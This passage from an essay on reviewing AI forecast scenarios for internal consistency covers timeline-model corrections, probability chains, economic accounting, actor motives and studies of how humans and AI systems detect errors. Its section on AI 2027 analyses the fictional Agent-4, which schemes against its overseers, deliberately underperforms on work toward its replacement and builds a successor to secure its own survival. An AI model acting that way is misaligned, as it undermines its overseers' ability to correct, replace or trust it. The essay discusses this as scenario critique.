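Titotal raised many smaller points, and the replies to them are just as varied.

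| Titotal's criticism | Authors' reply | What they changed | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies used to hold models back for longer before release, so true progress was slower than it looks. The write-up used this fact to argue for faster growth | Agreed | Removed the argument | Reason contradicts conclusion |
| One delay assumes a three-month doubling time, but superexponential runs would have reached about 1.3 months by then | "This might be true" | Stopped estimating the delays separately | Contradiction |
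| The "exponential" runs are faster than exponential once AI speeds up research | Hard to communicate | Added a qualifier | One word, two meanings |
| The RE-Bench ceiling does matter: below 1.5, AI would never match the best humans | True, but they meant within the range they had tested | Reworded the claim | Overstatement |
| The starting time horizon should be uncertain | Plausible, with little effect | Nothing | Disputed assumption |
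| The model is too complicated for so little data | Leaving effects out would mean adjusting for them by intuition | Nothing in principle | Disputed method |

### What the corrections did to the forecast

Titotal's deepest complaint was that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind its structure, which is a separate problem from inconsistency. Titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the same data, with the superhuman coder arriving anywhere from less than a year away to never. The authors liked that section and agreed with it, but they still think a flawed model plus judgement is better than judgement alone, because a person deciding whether to go to law school is betting on some timeline either way. More checking would not settle this disagreement, since both sides accept that the data allow many futures.

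Fixing the bugs had a large effect. The AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. Their corrections, along with a few small improvements by the authors, moved the simpler version's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The scenario was still possible, but considerably less likely under the corrected model.

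The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025. Its simulations start in 2012, so every run includes years whose outcomes are already known, and it no longer uses RE-Bench. According to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was 2028 when AI 2027 was published, and had moved to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035. Several newspapers made the change look bigger by comparing the old mode (the single most likely year), 2027, with the new median.

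The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed direction, moving Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. By November, as the opening section described, the team expected AI that could replace a whole research staff to arrive in 2027. Titotal was right about the bugs, but correcting them moved the forecast away from the one the team would hold a year later. A consistent model can be less accurate than an inconsistent one whose errors happen to push its forecast closer to the truth.

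The newer work is at least easier to check. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a forecast with only three inputs, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of five months for the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1), and a speed-up of 20x for an Automated Coder. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. A reviewer who doubled the total speed-up instead would repeat the mistake in the 2025 code and get January 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time that the team derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date is November 2027.

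In that update, the team also writes that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace. This fits if the Automated Coder arrives in the story around December 2026, 20 months after publication. The same assumption gives early 2028 at 60% of the pace, which matches the date Kokotajlo states. The mid-2027 figure looks wrong if a reader checks it against the scenario's superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone that comes 23 months after publication. At 75% of the pace, that milestone would take about 31 months (23 / 0.75) and arrive in November 2027.

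Kokotajlo was struck that this method, one based on revenue and the old one based on time horizons all gave nearly the same date, and he treats the agreement as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs to all three methods and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

### Probabilities that have to multiply

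A scenario can't be more likely than its least likely part. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that the *AI 2027* team had forced itself to predict specific goals for the scenario's AI systems, and gave those goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Anyone who accepts the 20% figure must give the whole scenario, read literally, a probability of 20% or less. The team knows this, and claimed to have chosen the most likely option only for large questions such as misalignment and government involvement.

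When an author gives a probability for each step, conditional on the earlier steps, the product of those probabilities should equal the stated overall probability. Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI is the standard example.

| Step, given the steps above it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can feasibly build AI that plans strategically and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
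| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building it so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building a version that does but is still attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some such systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

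Carlsmith's six original numbers multiply to about 5%, which matches his stated total. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The original numbers don't multiply to that, so a reader will want to know which ones changed. Raising each of the first five by only about a seventh would be enough to reach 10%.

Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps gives the probability of the whole scenario only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps happening. Suppose that two steps each have a 50% chance and always happen together. The chance of both is 50%, but someone who forgets to assume the first when judging the second will multiply and get 25%. Reviewers should check that the author asked for conditional probabilities and that the answers appear to be conditional. If a person would give the same number for the fifth step even if the first four had failed,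 they probably forgot to assume those steps had happened.

The rules of probability leave a lot of room for disagreement. In *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith and Kokotajlo discuss how much more computing power would be enough for dangerous AI. Carlsmith had given a 65% probability that a trillion times more would be enough, and 25% that a million times more would be. Kokotajlo thought that someone who says 80% for a trillion should say at least something like 40% for a million. The rules only require that the probability for a million be no higher than the probability for a trillion, and Carlsmith's numbers meet that requirement. Whether to spread the probability more evenly is a matter of judgement.

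A reviewer can also work backwards from a total to the average probability per step. According to the account of Carlsmith's review process, one of his reviewers gave steps that multiplied to 0.4% but would have guessed a couple of per cent. Six steps that multiply to 0.4% average about 40% each, using the geometric mean because the steps are multiplied. For a total of 2%, they would average 52%. The fivefold gap between the totals is therefore a difference of about twelve percentage points per step, which is well within the error of anyone's intuition. David Thorstad's total was 0.00002%, which requires six steps to average under 8%. At least one step must therefore be below 8%, which is a strong rejection of that part of the argument. This is consistent, and a critic can look for the disagreement there.

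Group figures are a common source of false alarms. Good Judgment published the superforecasters' medians, and the medians for individual steps don't have to multiply to the median total. For example, three people might give two steps probabilities of 90% and 10%, 50% and 50%, and 10% and 90%. The median for each step is 50%, which suggests a total of 25%. But the three people's own totals are 9%, 25% and 9%, so the median total is 9% even though nobody made a mistake.

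#### Do long chains understate the risk?

The multiple-stage fallacy, which Carlsmith already worried about, biases estimates from long chains of steps downwards. One commenter on his reviews argued that anyone can add steps such as "and the universe doesn't end first", and if people modestly give each one 99%, ten of them will cut the estimate by about a tenth. The commenter concluded that people should hesitate more over very low numbers than over very high ones, because giving a step 100% is no bolder than leaving it out. A chain also describes only one route to catastrophe, so if AI could cause one without, say, the third step being true, that risk has to be added separately.

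Some reviewers dealt with the problem by merging steps. One combined the last three because splitting them up didn't help, though none of them seemed silly. Kokotajlo multiplied his six numbers but said his real view was somewhat more pessimistic than the product, partly because of this bias.

Another commenter countered that a tiny probability isn't wrong in itself, since millions of distinct things could happen and most of them must have a tiny probability. The bias can also go the other way, through the conjunction fallacy, in which added detail makes a scenario seem more likely. Defenders of direct estimates usually give this too little weight, since a good story can inflate a gut feeling about the total probability.

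Reviewers should ask forecasters for both the probability of each step and a direct estimate of the total, as Good Judgment's survey did. If the product of the steps differs from the direct estimate, the two figures can't both be right, and the forecaster has to change a step, change the total or name a route that the steps leave out. Reviewers shouldn't automatically prefer either figure.

### Who pays, and who buys

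A scenario's revenue figures also have to fit the size of the world economy. For its revenue-based forecast, the AI Futures Project assumes that the leading AI company's revenue is currently growing five to seven times a year, and it expects this growth to slow soon. It has to slow, because a company that starts with, say, $50 billion a year and grows sixfold annually would take in about $65 trillion a year after four years, more than half of current world output. After five years it would take in $390 trillion, about three times current world output. A scenario could keep that pace for five years only if the world economy also grew enormously, in which case the rest of the story should look very different.

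Scenarios about mass unemployment need a subtler version of the same check. In any economy, the value of output equals both the income people earn from producing it and the amount spent on it. Suppose a country produces 100 units, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to owners. If AI raises output to 120 while wages fall to 40, owners must receive 80. Somebody must also buy all 120 units, so if workers can afford only 40, the other 80 must go to owners, investors, the government or foreigners. A scenario in which output booms, workers are destitute, and nobody else spends more doesn't account for who buys the output. Firms could accumulate unsold goods for a few months, which statisticians count as investment, but they wouldn't do so for years.

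The British government's Transformation Economy scenario avoids this contradiction, because weak demand also holds back output in it. But if total output hardly rises, owners can't be gaining much from growth, and most of what they gain must be what workers lose.

The scenario attributes the missing spending to profits going overseas, but that explanation also needs another step. Foreigners who earn pounds can spend them on British goods, which would support demand, or on British assets such as bonds and houses, which would support it much less. The explanation works if they mostly buy assets. It also helps that the scenario's designers ruled out any new UK government policy, since a real government facing such a slump would probably cut taxes or spend more.

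## Checking motives and missing causes

A scenario in which a government does nothing about an economic slump may contain no arithmetic errors, but readers will still want to know why the government doesn't act. For each event in a scenario, reviewers can check whether each actor does what its stated aims and its knowledge at that date imply, and whether everything the event needs already exists by then.

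Reviewers can easily forget to consider what characters know, because readers often know more. In September 2027 of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to suspend Agent-4. Their hesitation fits what they know, even though it looks absurd to readers who know that Agent-4 is scheming. The leaders have only circumstantial evidence, and they know that DeepCent is two months behind.

Authors can also answer a question about motive before anyone asks it. The fictional company OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, yet in May 2027 the British government knows nothing about the new systems. "AI 2027" explains in half a sentence that the company had defined deployment to mean external deployment only.

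### Is the world in equilibrium?

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) includes a general test for motives. The essay is mainly about scenario scrutiny, the group's term for testing policy proposals by writing them into stories. For example, anyone who wants to beat China in the AI race has to write down what the United States does with its lead in the year after it wins.

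The test is whether the world in the scenario is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. If an actor has a better move, the author should explain why the actor doesn't make it. The group accepts that real actors miss opportunities through ignorance or poor coordination, but wants the author to state those reasons explicitly.

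An invented example shows how this works for a treaty. Suppose two governments agree to pause AI development. Each values a pause that both keep at 3, an open race at 2, and a pause that only the other side keeps at 4. If one side catches the other cheating, the pause collapses into a race. With a probability *p* of detection, cheating is worth

4(1 − p) + 2p = 4 − 2p,

which is more than 3 whenever *p* is below one half. A story in which both governments keep the pause is therefore in equilibrium only if each would catch the other at least half the time. If the story includes no way to catch anyone, a reviewer should ask why neither side cheats.

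### A pause that needed a missing technology

The AI Futures Project met this problem while writing its next scenario, which became *AI 2040*. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. As they wrote out the events, they realised that a robust agreement would be much more difficult without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology did not exist yet. They added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. In the team's view, this made the scenario more consistent, and it also changed their current policy priorities.

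The original draft was logically possible, since two governments can sign a treaty that neither can check. The team could have kept the technology out and made the agreement weak, or moved the pause to a later date. Adding the programme let them keep the pause robust and early. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) offers some support for this repair, concluding that research and development now can improve the prospects for later agreements by reducing costs and security concerns.

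A scenario can lack the precondition for an event and still be consistent if the event never happens. In August 2027 of *AI 2027*, diplomats wonder how anyone could monitor and enforce an AI treaty, and they have no good answer. But American officials prefer to extend their lead, so no treaty follows and the story doesn't need monitoring and enforcement technology at that point.

A repair like the verification programme works only if somebody pays for it and it finishes in time. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that by the project's own assessment, many essential verification systems do not exist, and core work on physical inspection and other tasks is not started or not on track. Yet the story moves from immature prototypes to mutual inspections. The assessment and the story can both be right if the inspections come late enough, so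 a reviewer should compare the time the story allows with the time the work needs.

The authors caught the flaw in their draft themselves, but they still expect external reviewers and readers to help find the confusions that remain. They warn of "illusory confidence", in which someone writes a detailed scenario and becomes surer of it while remaining confused about the parts they glossed over.

One commenter on the essay named authority as a precondition that authors often skip. When a government halts a training run in a story, somebody must have the power to order the halt and somebody must be able to enforce it. *AI 2027* handles this well when the White House considers giving OpenBrain its rivals' datacentres, because it names the law the White House would use, the Defense Production Act.

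### Would Agent-4 build its own successor?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 designs a more powerful system, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Gatlen, a reader who published a response to the scenario, doubts this step, which is one of the most important in the scenario. By Gatlen's reading, Agent-4 has about a month, from October to November 2027, to make sure Agent-5 will serve it. Gatlen thinks this is too little time to solve alignment, and that an AI that hadn't solved it would stall to avoid making itself obsolete. It could, for example, quietly write worse code or raise alarms about Agent-5 during testing.

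This is a good objection to motive because it starts from an aim the story gives Agent-4, self-preservation, and argues that building Agent-5 would endanger it. But the text contains several answers. Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, so inside the collective "a year passes every week" and a month is more than four years. Although it lacks the computing power for all its experiments, it still makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress each week. It also postpones most of the hard questions by giving Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Stalling is also risky because if Agent-4 stopped being useful, the humans would notice and train that behaviour away.

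The story includes some of the stalling that Gatlen expects. Agent-4 deliberately underperforms on research that would lead to its own replacement. This is consistent with Agent-4 being about to build its replacement if it is holding back only the work that would produce a successor it doesn't control.

Gatlen's objection therefore shows a different expectation rather than a contradiction in the scenario. Gatlen's own estimates are a 7.4% chance that a month would be enough for sufficient alignment and a 21.3% chance that Agent-4 would think it had been enough. Agent-4 acts on what it believes, so its motive depends only on the second possibility, which Gatlen considers unlikely but possible.

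A harder question for a reviewer of the same passage is why Agent-4 can align Agent-5 when Agent-3 could not align Agent-4. Agent-3 tried to align Agent-4 with OpenBrain's rules and failed, partly because it could not tell success from failure and partly because decision-makers would not give up enough performance for safety. AI 2027 calls aligning Agent-5 difficult but adds that "Agent-4 is up to the challenge". Agent-4 should be more willing to sacrifice performance because its own survival is at stake, but it still has to judge a system more capable than itself.

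### Why is only the Chinese rival close?

Gatlen also finds it inconsistent that DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain while other American companies, such as Anthropic and DeepMind, barely appear. Scott Alexander, a co-author, had explained that progress becomes so fast that even a small lead in time turns into a big gap in capabilities. Gatlen replies that the same should be true of DeepCent.

But the story gives DeepCent help that the American companies don't get. Besides stealing Agent-2, China learns the design of Agent-3 from a spy and devotes almost all its computing power to one company. The American rivals also remain in the story. In July 2027 they release systems approaching the one OpenBrain had in January, which puts them about six months behind, within the three to nine months given at the start.

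DeepCent's figures are also consistent. In August its AIs multiply the pace of its research by 10, which was OpenBrain's multiplier in June. OpenBrain's multiplier has reached 25 by August, so a two-month lag produces a large gap in speed, as Alexander's argument predicts. Gatlen reasonably argues that staff and ideas would spread between American labs and keep them closer, but this is again a disagreement with the forecast rather than evidence of an inconsistency in it.

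Another critic, in *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, complains that the scenario gives no reason why OpenBrain should dominate. A commenter answers that OpenBrain is the name for whichever company is ahead. That explains why OpenBrain leads when the story begins but not why it still leads two years later, so a reviewer should look for a cause, such as its early automation of its own research.

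### Giving each actor a player

A scenario's author can have China sign a treaty because the plot needs one. In a tabletop exercise, a different person plays each actor, and the person playing China has no reason to help the plot. The AI Futures Project says its own exercise produces scenarios roughly in equilibrium because each participant follows the incentives and goals of an assigned role.

A reviewer could use the same method on a finished draft. The players would be told the situation on the eve of the treaty and what their own actor knows, but not what happens next. If China signs in the draft but the player representing China refuses, the reviewer can ask what would have changed the player's mind. The answer might be something the author left out, such as a right to inspect American datacentres.

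If the player does sign, the reviewer learns less. The organisers usually write the role descriptions, so if they misunderstand what Beijing wants, the player will too. Players who share the authors' views will find the moves in the scenario natural. Nobody can play a superhuman AI well, since that would require moves that no human could think of. Players may also assume that a technology exists because the organisers never said it doesn't. These exercises are therefore better at exposing weak motives than missing causes.

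A few games are also poor evidence about rare moves. If one group in ten would make a particular move, the chance that nobody makes it is 66% in four games and still 7% in 25.

### Governments that act on whim

A reader of the scrutiny essay objected that the equilibrium test "goes out the window" with presidents like Donald Trump. The reader argued that tariffs and incoherent export controls seem to come from ego or whim and serve no national interest. In the reader's example, if Xi Jinping insulted the president's AI policy on television, American incentives would stay the same but American policy would change massively.

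The AI Futures Project replied that it doesn't claim the world is in equilibrium and uses the question as a sanity check. If a plan works only when a major actor acts significantly against its incentives, that counts against the plan, but its authors can still argue that the president probably will behave irrationally in the required way.

The same rule applies to stories. Vanity can be one of an actor's stated aims, and a president who wants above all to look strong has a motive for rejecting a good treaty after an insult. The reviewer can then check whether the president is still as easily offended a few months later, when the plot requires patience. A scenario is suspect if a leader acts on whim only when the author has no other way to reach the next event.

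If a scenario's author doesn't describe the president's character, critics will judge the president by their own idea of politicians. In the discussion of *AGI Probably Not 2027*, one critic finds the executive branch in *AI 2027* implausibly far-sighted, but admits that anger about American tariffs may be affecting this judgement. The critic in *Most Questionable Details* has nearly the opposite complaint, that the president is surprisingly credulous in asking an AI called Safer-3 for geopolitical advice in February 2028.

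A reviewer can test the second complaint against the text. In August 2027 the president worried that the AIs might not be entirely on America's side, so something must have changed his mind. Safer-3 appears only in the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain has replaced Agent-4 with systems that people can check more easily. That is a reason to trust the AIs more, though the critic may still find it too weak.

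The critic also doubts that the White House could set up an oversight committee within a month, and finds the forced sale of rival companies' computing power "bizarre but explicable". Some odd events are not a flaw in a scenario. Mowshowitz observes about *AI 2040*, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, that a scenario without any unlikely events would be even more unlikely.

### When authors suspend a motive on purpose

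The Government Office for Science leaves new UK policies out of its scenarios, although it said in the 2023 edition that it was "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030. This omission makes British ministers strangely passive. In the Transformation Economy scenario, they introduce no policy in response to large protests, even though AI has become the decisive political issue.

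The rule creates a gap in motive, but it is a declared convention, not an error. Officials want to add a policy to each future and see what it changes, which would be hard if the future already included a similar one. A reviewer should note the convention once rather than report it as a fault in every scenario.

The reviewer still has to check that the authors follow the convention and describe it the same way throughout. The Five Eyes safety standards in Augmented Growth may break it. The Government Office for Science usually excludes intervention by the UK government, but its list of limitations puts "government interventions" out of scope. Take-Off would break this broader rule, because the leading American companies have joined a public-private partnership and China has nationalised its AI sector. The office could fix this by adding "UK" to the limitation.

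A convention can also mislead readers about the range of possible futures. In 2023 the office left out largely benign scenarios because most of the experts it consulted thought that good outcomes would require government action. The five troubled futures it described are therefore not evidence that trouble is likely.

*AI 2040* uses the opposite convention. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario is deliberately a bit optimistic and assumes that the government does what the authors recommend. That assumption explains why the United States makes a deal in *AI 2040* despite its significant lead in 2029. In *AI 2027*, China wants an arms control treaty because it is losing the race, and the United States ignores its overtures.

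The convention explains what Washington does, but the scenario also has to explain why Beijing signs. The reason it gives is that China would otherwise fall further behind and lose its power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether an American lead of about eight months would grow, and whether Chinese leaders would see it as fatal. One of the scenario's authors replied that the argument would be significantly undermined if China caught up, or didn't realise the danger of being a few months behind, though the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. The criticism identifies a claim on which the treaty depends, but not a contradiction, since the American lead is part of the story.

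China also needs a reason to keep the deal. The AI Futures Project gives a secret Chinese project less than a 10% chance of staying undetected and moving fast enough to win, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth starting. That conclusion also depends on how much China would lose if the project failed, which the AI Futures Project needs to state. At a 10% chance of success, the gamble would be worth taking if China would gain more than nine times as much from winning as it would lose from failing.

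One reader argues that China wins whatever happens to the secret project, because the agreement slows the United States down. But the agreement slows the United States down even if China complies. If inspectors found the project, the United States would presumably speed up again, so cheating would risk the slowdown that the reader thinks China wants.

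## How many errors human and machine reviewers catch

To check a scenario's dates, totals or motives, a reviewer has to notice when something is wrong. In experiments, people often miss errors even when told to look for them. The most relevant experiment would be to plant contradictions in an AI scenario and count how many reviewers find, but nobody appears to have published one. The closest evidence comes from studies of short texts, medical reports and scientific papers, and some of these studies resemble scenario review much more than others.

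### Contradictions between neighbouring sentences

Readers can miss a contradiction between two adjacent sentences. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, gave 94 psychology students short texts, warned them that a text could contain contradictions and asked them to search for these. One text ended with a sentence about erratic changes in voters' opinions and another explaining why the opinions were stable. Half the students read a single paragraph, and the other half read it after two introductory paragraphs.

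The last sentence also came in two versions, one that referred to "this stability" as if the text had already mentioned it and one that presented the stability as a new conclusion.

| Length of text | Found it when phrased as already known | Found it when phrased as new |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 42 of 47 (89%) | 32 of 47 (68%) |
| Three paragraphs | 30 of 47 (64%) | 18 of 47 (38%) |

Adding two harmless introductory paragraphs sharply reduced detection, even though the contradictory sentences were still next to each other. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers look back when a phrase like "this stability" refers to something earlier, but simply add a new conclusion to what they already know. If so, readers of *AI Scenarios 2030* have some chance of noticing a problem with "the 2030 slowdown", because the phrase refers to something earlier. They are less likely to notice when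 a scenario introduces a new event that an earlier page ruled out.

In the hardest version, about half the students missed the contradiction and still rated their understanding at 3 or 4 out of 4. A reviewer's impression of consistency is therefore weak evidence that a draft is consistent.

The same group had earlier tested readers on a 1,600-word text in which a late passage contradicted something the text implied but never stated. In the second of two such studies, 95% of readers were confident they understood the passage, and in interviews afterwards none said they had noticed the contradiction. Many contradictions in scenarios also depend on an unstated premise. But a reviewer who is looking for contradictions should do better than these readers, who had not been asked to look for any.

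*Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (Otero and Kintsch, 1992) found that readers who missed a contradiction often recalled only one of the two statements, or neither, or explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch think these readers missed it because they held too firmly to their overall interpretation of the text or to their prior beliefs. Someone who has decided that *AI 2027* is a story about a race may barely register a sentence in which a company slows down.

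Readers also take longer over sentences that don't fit, which suggests that they register the problem at some level. Yet in *Text validation* (Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit, 2023), people overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies when asked whether such sentences were consistent with what came before. When the researchers turned the sentences into explicit questions, people did about as well on the inconsistent ones as on the consistent ones. This favours turning a claim list into questions. A reviewer of the Diplomacy scenario who asks "Does this passage fit?" may well let it through, whereas one who asks "Who had stopped work on AI capabilities before mid-2028?" has to look for a page that doesn't exist.

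### A trial report with 39 discrepancies

The closest human test of consistency review is *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, by Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015). They asked 260 readers, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published report on stem-cell treatment for heart failure. The report had 39 discrepancies, a term they used in much the same sense as "internal inconsistency". In one, a measurement fell from 1546 to 1539, but the table gave the change as −29.3.

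On average, readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. One reader found 26, so the task was not hopeless. Even people who had published research and spent at least the median time on the report found only 11.5%.

Part of the explanation is that many readers drifted away from the task. Only 30% said afterwards that they had looked for discrepancies in both main tables. Many had been comparing the two groups of patients or thinking about the conclusions, as people normally do with a medical report. Readers of AI scenarios probably drift in a similar way and start asking whether the future described is likely.

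Some errors are much harder to find than others. None of the 260 readers noticed that the report implied a patient had a negative score on a scale of heart failure, which is impossible. If each reader, working separately, had a 4.7% chance of noticing each of the 39 discrepancies, the group would almost certainly have found them all. Having over 100 commenters, as *AI 2027* did, therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone found the difficult errors.

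The 95% miss rate probably doesn't apply to scenario review. Half the readers were medical students, the median reader spent 20 minutes, and Cole and colleagues had chosen the report because it contained so many problems. A reviewer with a claim list and a whole day should do far better. Inconsistencies may be harder to spot in a scenario, though, because the numbers that need comparing may be forty pages apart rather than close together in a table.

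### Journal reviewers and planted errors

Peer reviewers at medical journals catch roughly a quarter to a third of the serious errors that experimenters plant. Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two weaknesses. No reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the average.

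A larger experiment ten years later gave similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers at the *BMJ* three papers, each with nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

These counts include only the errors reviewers reported, and reviewers may have noticed more. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one reviewer from a *BMJ* experiment with eight planted errors recalls listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the journal wanted. That is reasonable when advising an editor, who needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper. Scenario writers want a list of every error, and they should tell their reviewers so.

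The planted errors were also mostly faults of method, such as biased randomisation, which reviewers need some research training to recognise. Finding contradictions takes less expertise but more patience, so the experiments are better evidence about ordinary expert review, which CFG and the *AI 2027* team both used, than about a dedicated search for inconsistencies.

### Training, checklists and assigned tasks

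Short training courses help reviewers only briefly. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), some reviewers attended a workshop and others used a self-taught package. Both groups then found significantly more major errors than untrained reviewers. Six months later the benefit was no longer apparent, according to a summary on a website run by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes openness in peer review.

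Reviewers who fill in a checklist as they read seem to do much better. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. After an online lesson, each used a checklist tool to examine one manuscript for missing information in eight areas, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments. They caught 86% of the incomplete areas, compared with 20% for the journals' own reviewers, even when all the reports on a manuscript were combined.

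The junior researchers also compared each manuscript with the trial's public registration to see whether the main outcome had changed. They caught 61% of the changes, while the ordinary reviewers caught 11%. This task is much like comparing a scenario with its supporting documents.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because nobody had asked the ordinary reviewers to do these particular checks. It measures the combined effect of the checklist, the lesson and the narrow assignment. This hardly matters for a scenario team, which can provide all three.

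Checklists also produced more false alarms. When the main outcome had not changed, the junior researchers correctly said so 77% of the time and the ordinary reviewers 98% of the time. If ten of 100 pairs of passages conflict, a reviewer with the junior researchers' rates would find six of the conflicts and raise about 21 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be right. A reviewer with the ordinary reviewers' rates would find one conflict and raise two false alarms. Most scenario authors would prefer the first reviewer if checking an alarm takes only a few minutes.

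Giving reviewers information without assigning them a task may achieve nothing. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* mentions a trial that sent peer reviewers each study's registration details and found no effect. The *AI 2027* team had as little success when it simply sent its timeline write-up to people reading the drafts. The same paper also mentions a feasibility study that assigned one reviewer to check for discrepancies, which is closer to what a scenario team needs.

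### Judging somebody else's argument

People accept reasons from themselves that they would reject from a stranger. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by deceiving participants. In the first of two experiments, 237 people recruited online answered five logic problems, each with an unstated premise, and explained their answers. They then saw the problems again alongside what they took to be another participant's answer and explanation, and could change their own answers.

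For one problem, the researchers told participants that they had given a different answer from the one they gave, and presented their real answer and explanation as someone else's. The researchers excluded about half the participants, who said afterwards that they had noticed. Of the remaining 108, 56% rejected their own argument. In the second experiment the figure was 58%.

Trouche and colleagues report that people rejected 66% of their own invalid arguments and 41% of their valid ones, so an outsider is useful but also raises false alarms. In the first experiment, 42 of the 60 arguments that people rejected (70%) were invalid. Invalid arguments made up 59% of those they saw, so the rejections were only modestly better than chance at picking out the invalid ones.

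This is some of the best evidence for outside review, but the participants believed that the stranger disagreed with them. Trouche and colleagues argue that people check an argument thoroughly mainly when they disagree with its conclusion. An outsider who already expects superhuman AI in 2027 may therefore read *AI 2027* almost as uncritically as its authors did.

### How a language model searches for conflicts

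The simplest way to use a language model is to give it the whole scenario and ask for contradictions. A more thorough way is to have it follow the claim-list method. The model extracts and tags the claims, copying the source sentence for each, and then checks each pair of claims that share a tag to see whether both can be true. For each pair it flags as a possible contradiction, it returns both passages and the rule they break, and a person reads the passages in context.

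False alarms increase with the number of comparisons. If a model wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs as inconsistent, comparing every pair in the earlier 200-claim list would produce about 199 false alarms, while comparing only the pairs that share a tag would produce about nine. The model may also mistake a character's opinion for the narrator's, so each claim needs a note of who is speaking.

Distant passages are difficult to check against each other even when the whole document fits into the model's input. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single run can run out of reasoning capacity before examining everything, and that several separate runs may all concentrate on the same sections. The tool, PAT, first groups pages by theme; groups can overlap and include pages that aren't consecutive. A separate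 agent then studies each group with the full paper available for reference, and another agent merges the reports. In a scenario, one group might contain every page that mentions OpenBrain's computing power, from the story, the technical boxes and the appendices.

Unstated premises can cause a model to miss real inconsistencies or report false ones. A model can detect that a US President newly inaugurated in July 2031 is odd only if it supplies the dates of presidential terms. But if it uses a premise the scenario doesn't share, such as that a data centre takes 18 months to build, it will report a conflict that the authors can dismiss.

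### The tests of 2023 to 2025

Early results were poor. *ContraDoc* (Li et al., 2023) tested four models on documents with planted contradictions. GPT-4 did best and could outperform people, but it was unreliable when a contradiction depended on nuance or context.

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) planted plot holes in short stories, which resemble risk scenarios more than scientific papers do. The models of the time struggled to detect them, however much reasoning they were allowed, and did worse on longer stories. Model-written summaries and stories also contained more plot holes than the human originals, so a team that has a model summarise its scenario should check the summary against the original text.

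SPOT (Son and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could find real errors in 83 published papers that their authors had later corrected or withdrawn. The best model found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error.

### What reviewers built on 2026 models find

Current models with good instructions find most of the errors in similar tests. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers on them. In astrophysics, their own system, Skepthical, found 70.6% of the errors. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81.1% and Skepthical found 76.7%, but a gap of that size could be due to chance.

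Two of the four error types, numerical errors and a mixed group, resemble contradictions in scenarios. In both fields, the best systems found 91.1% of the numerical errors, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. The best systems found 82–85% of the mixed group, which includes typing errors, methods that don't match results, and abstracts that contradict the body of the paper. The strongest systems also found 57–73% of the errors the experimenters designed to be subtle.

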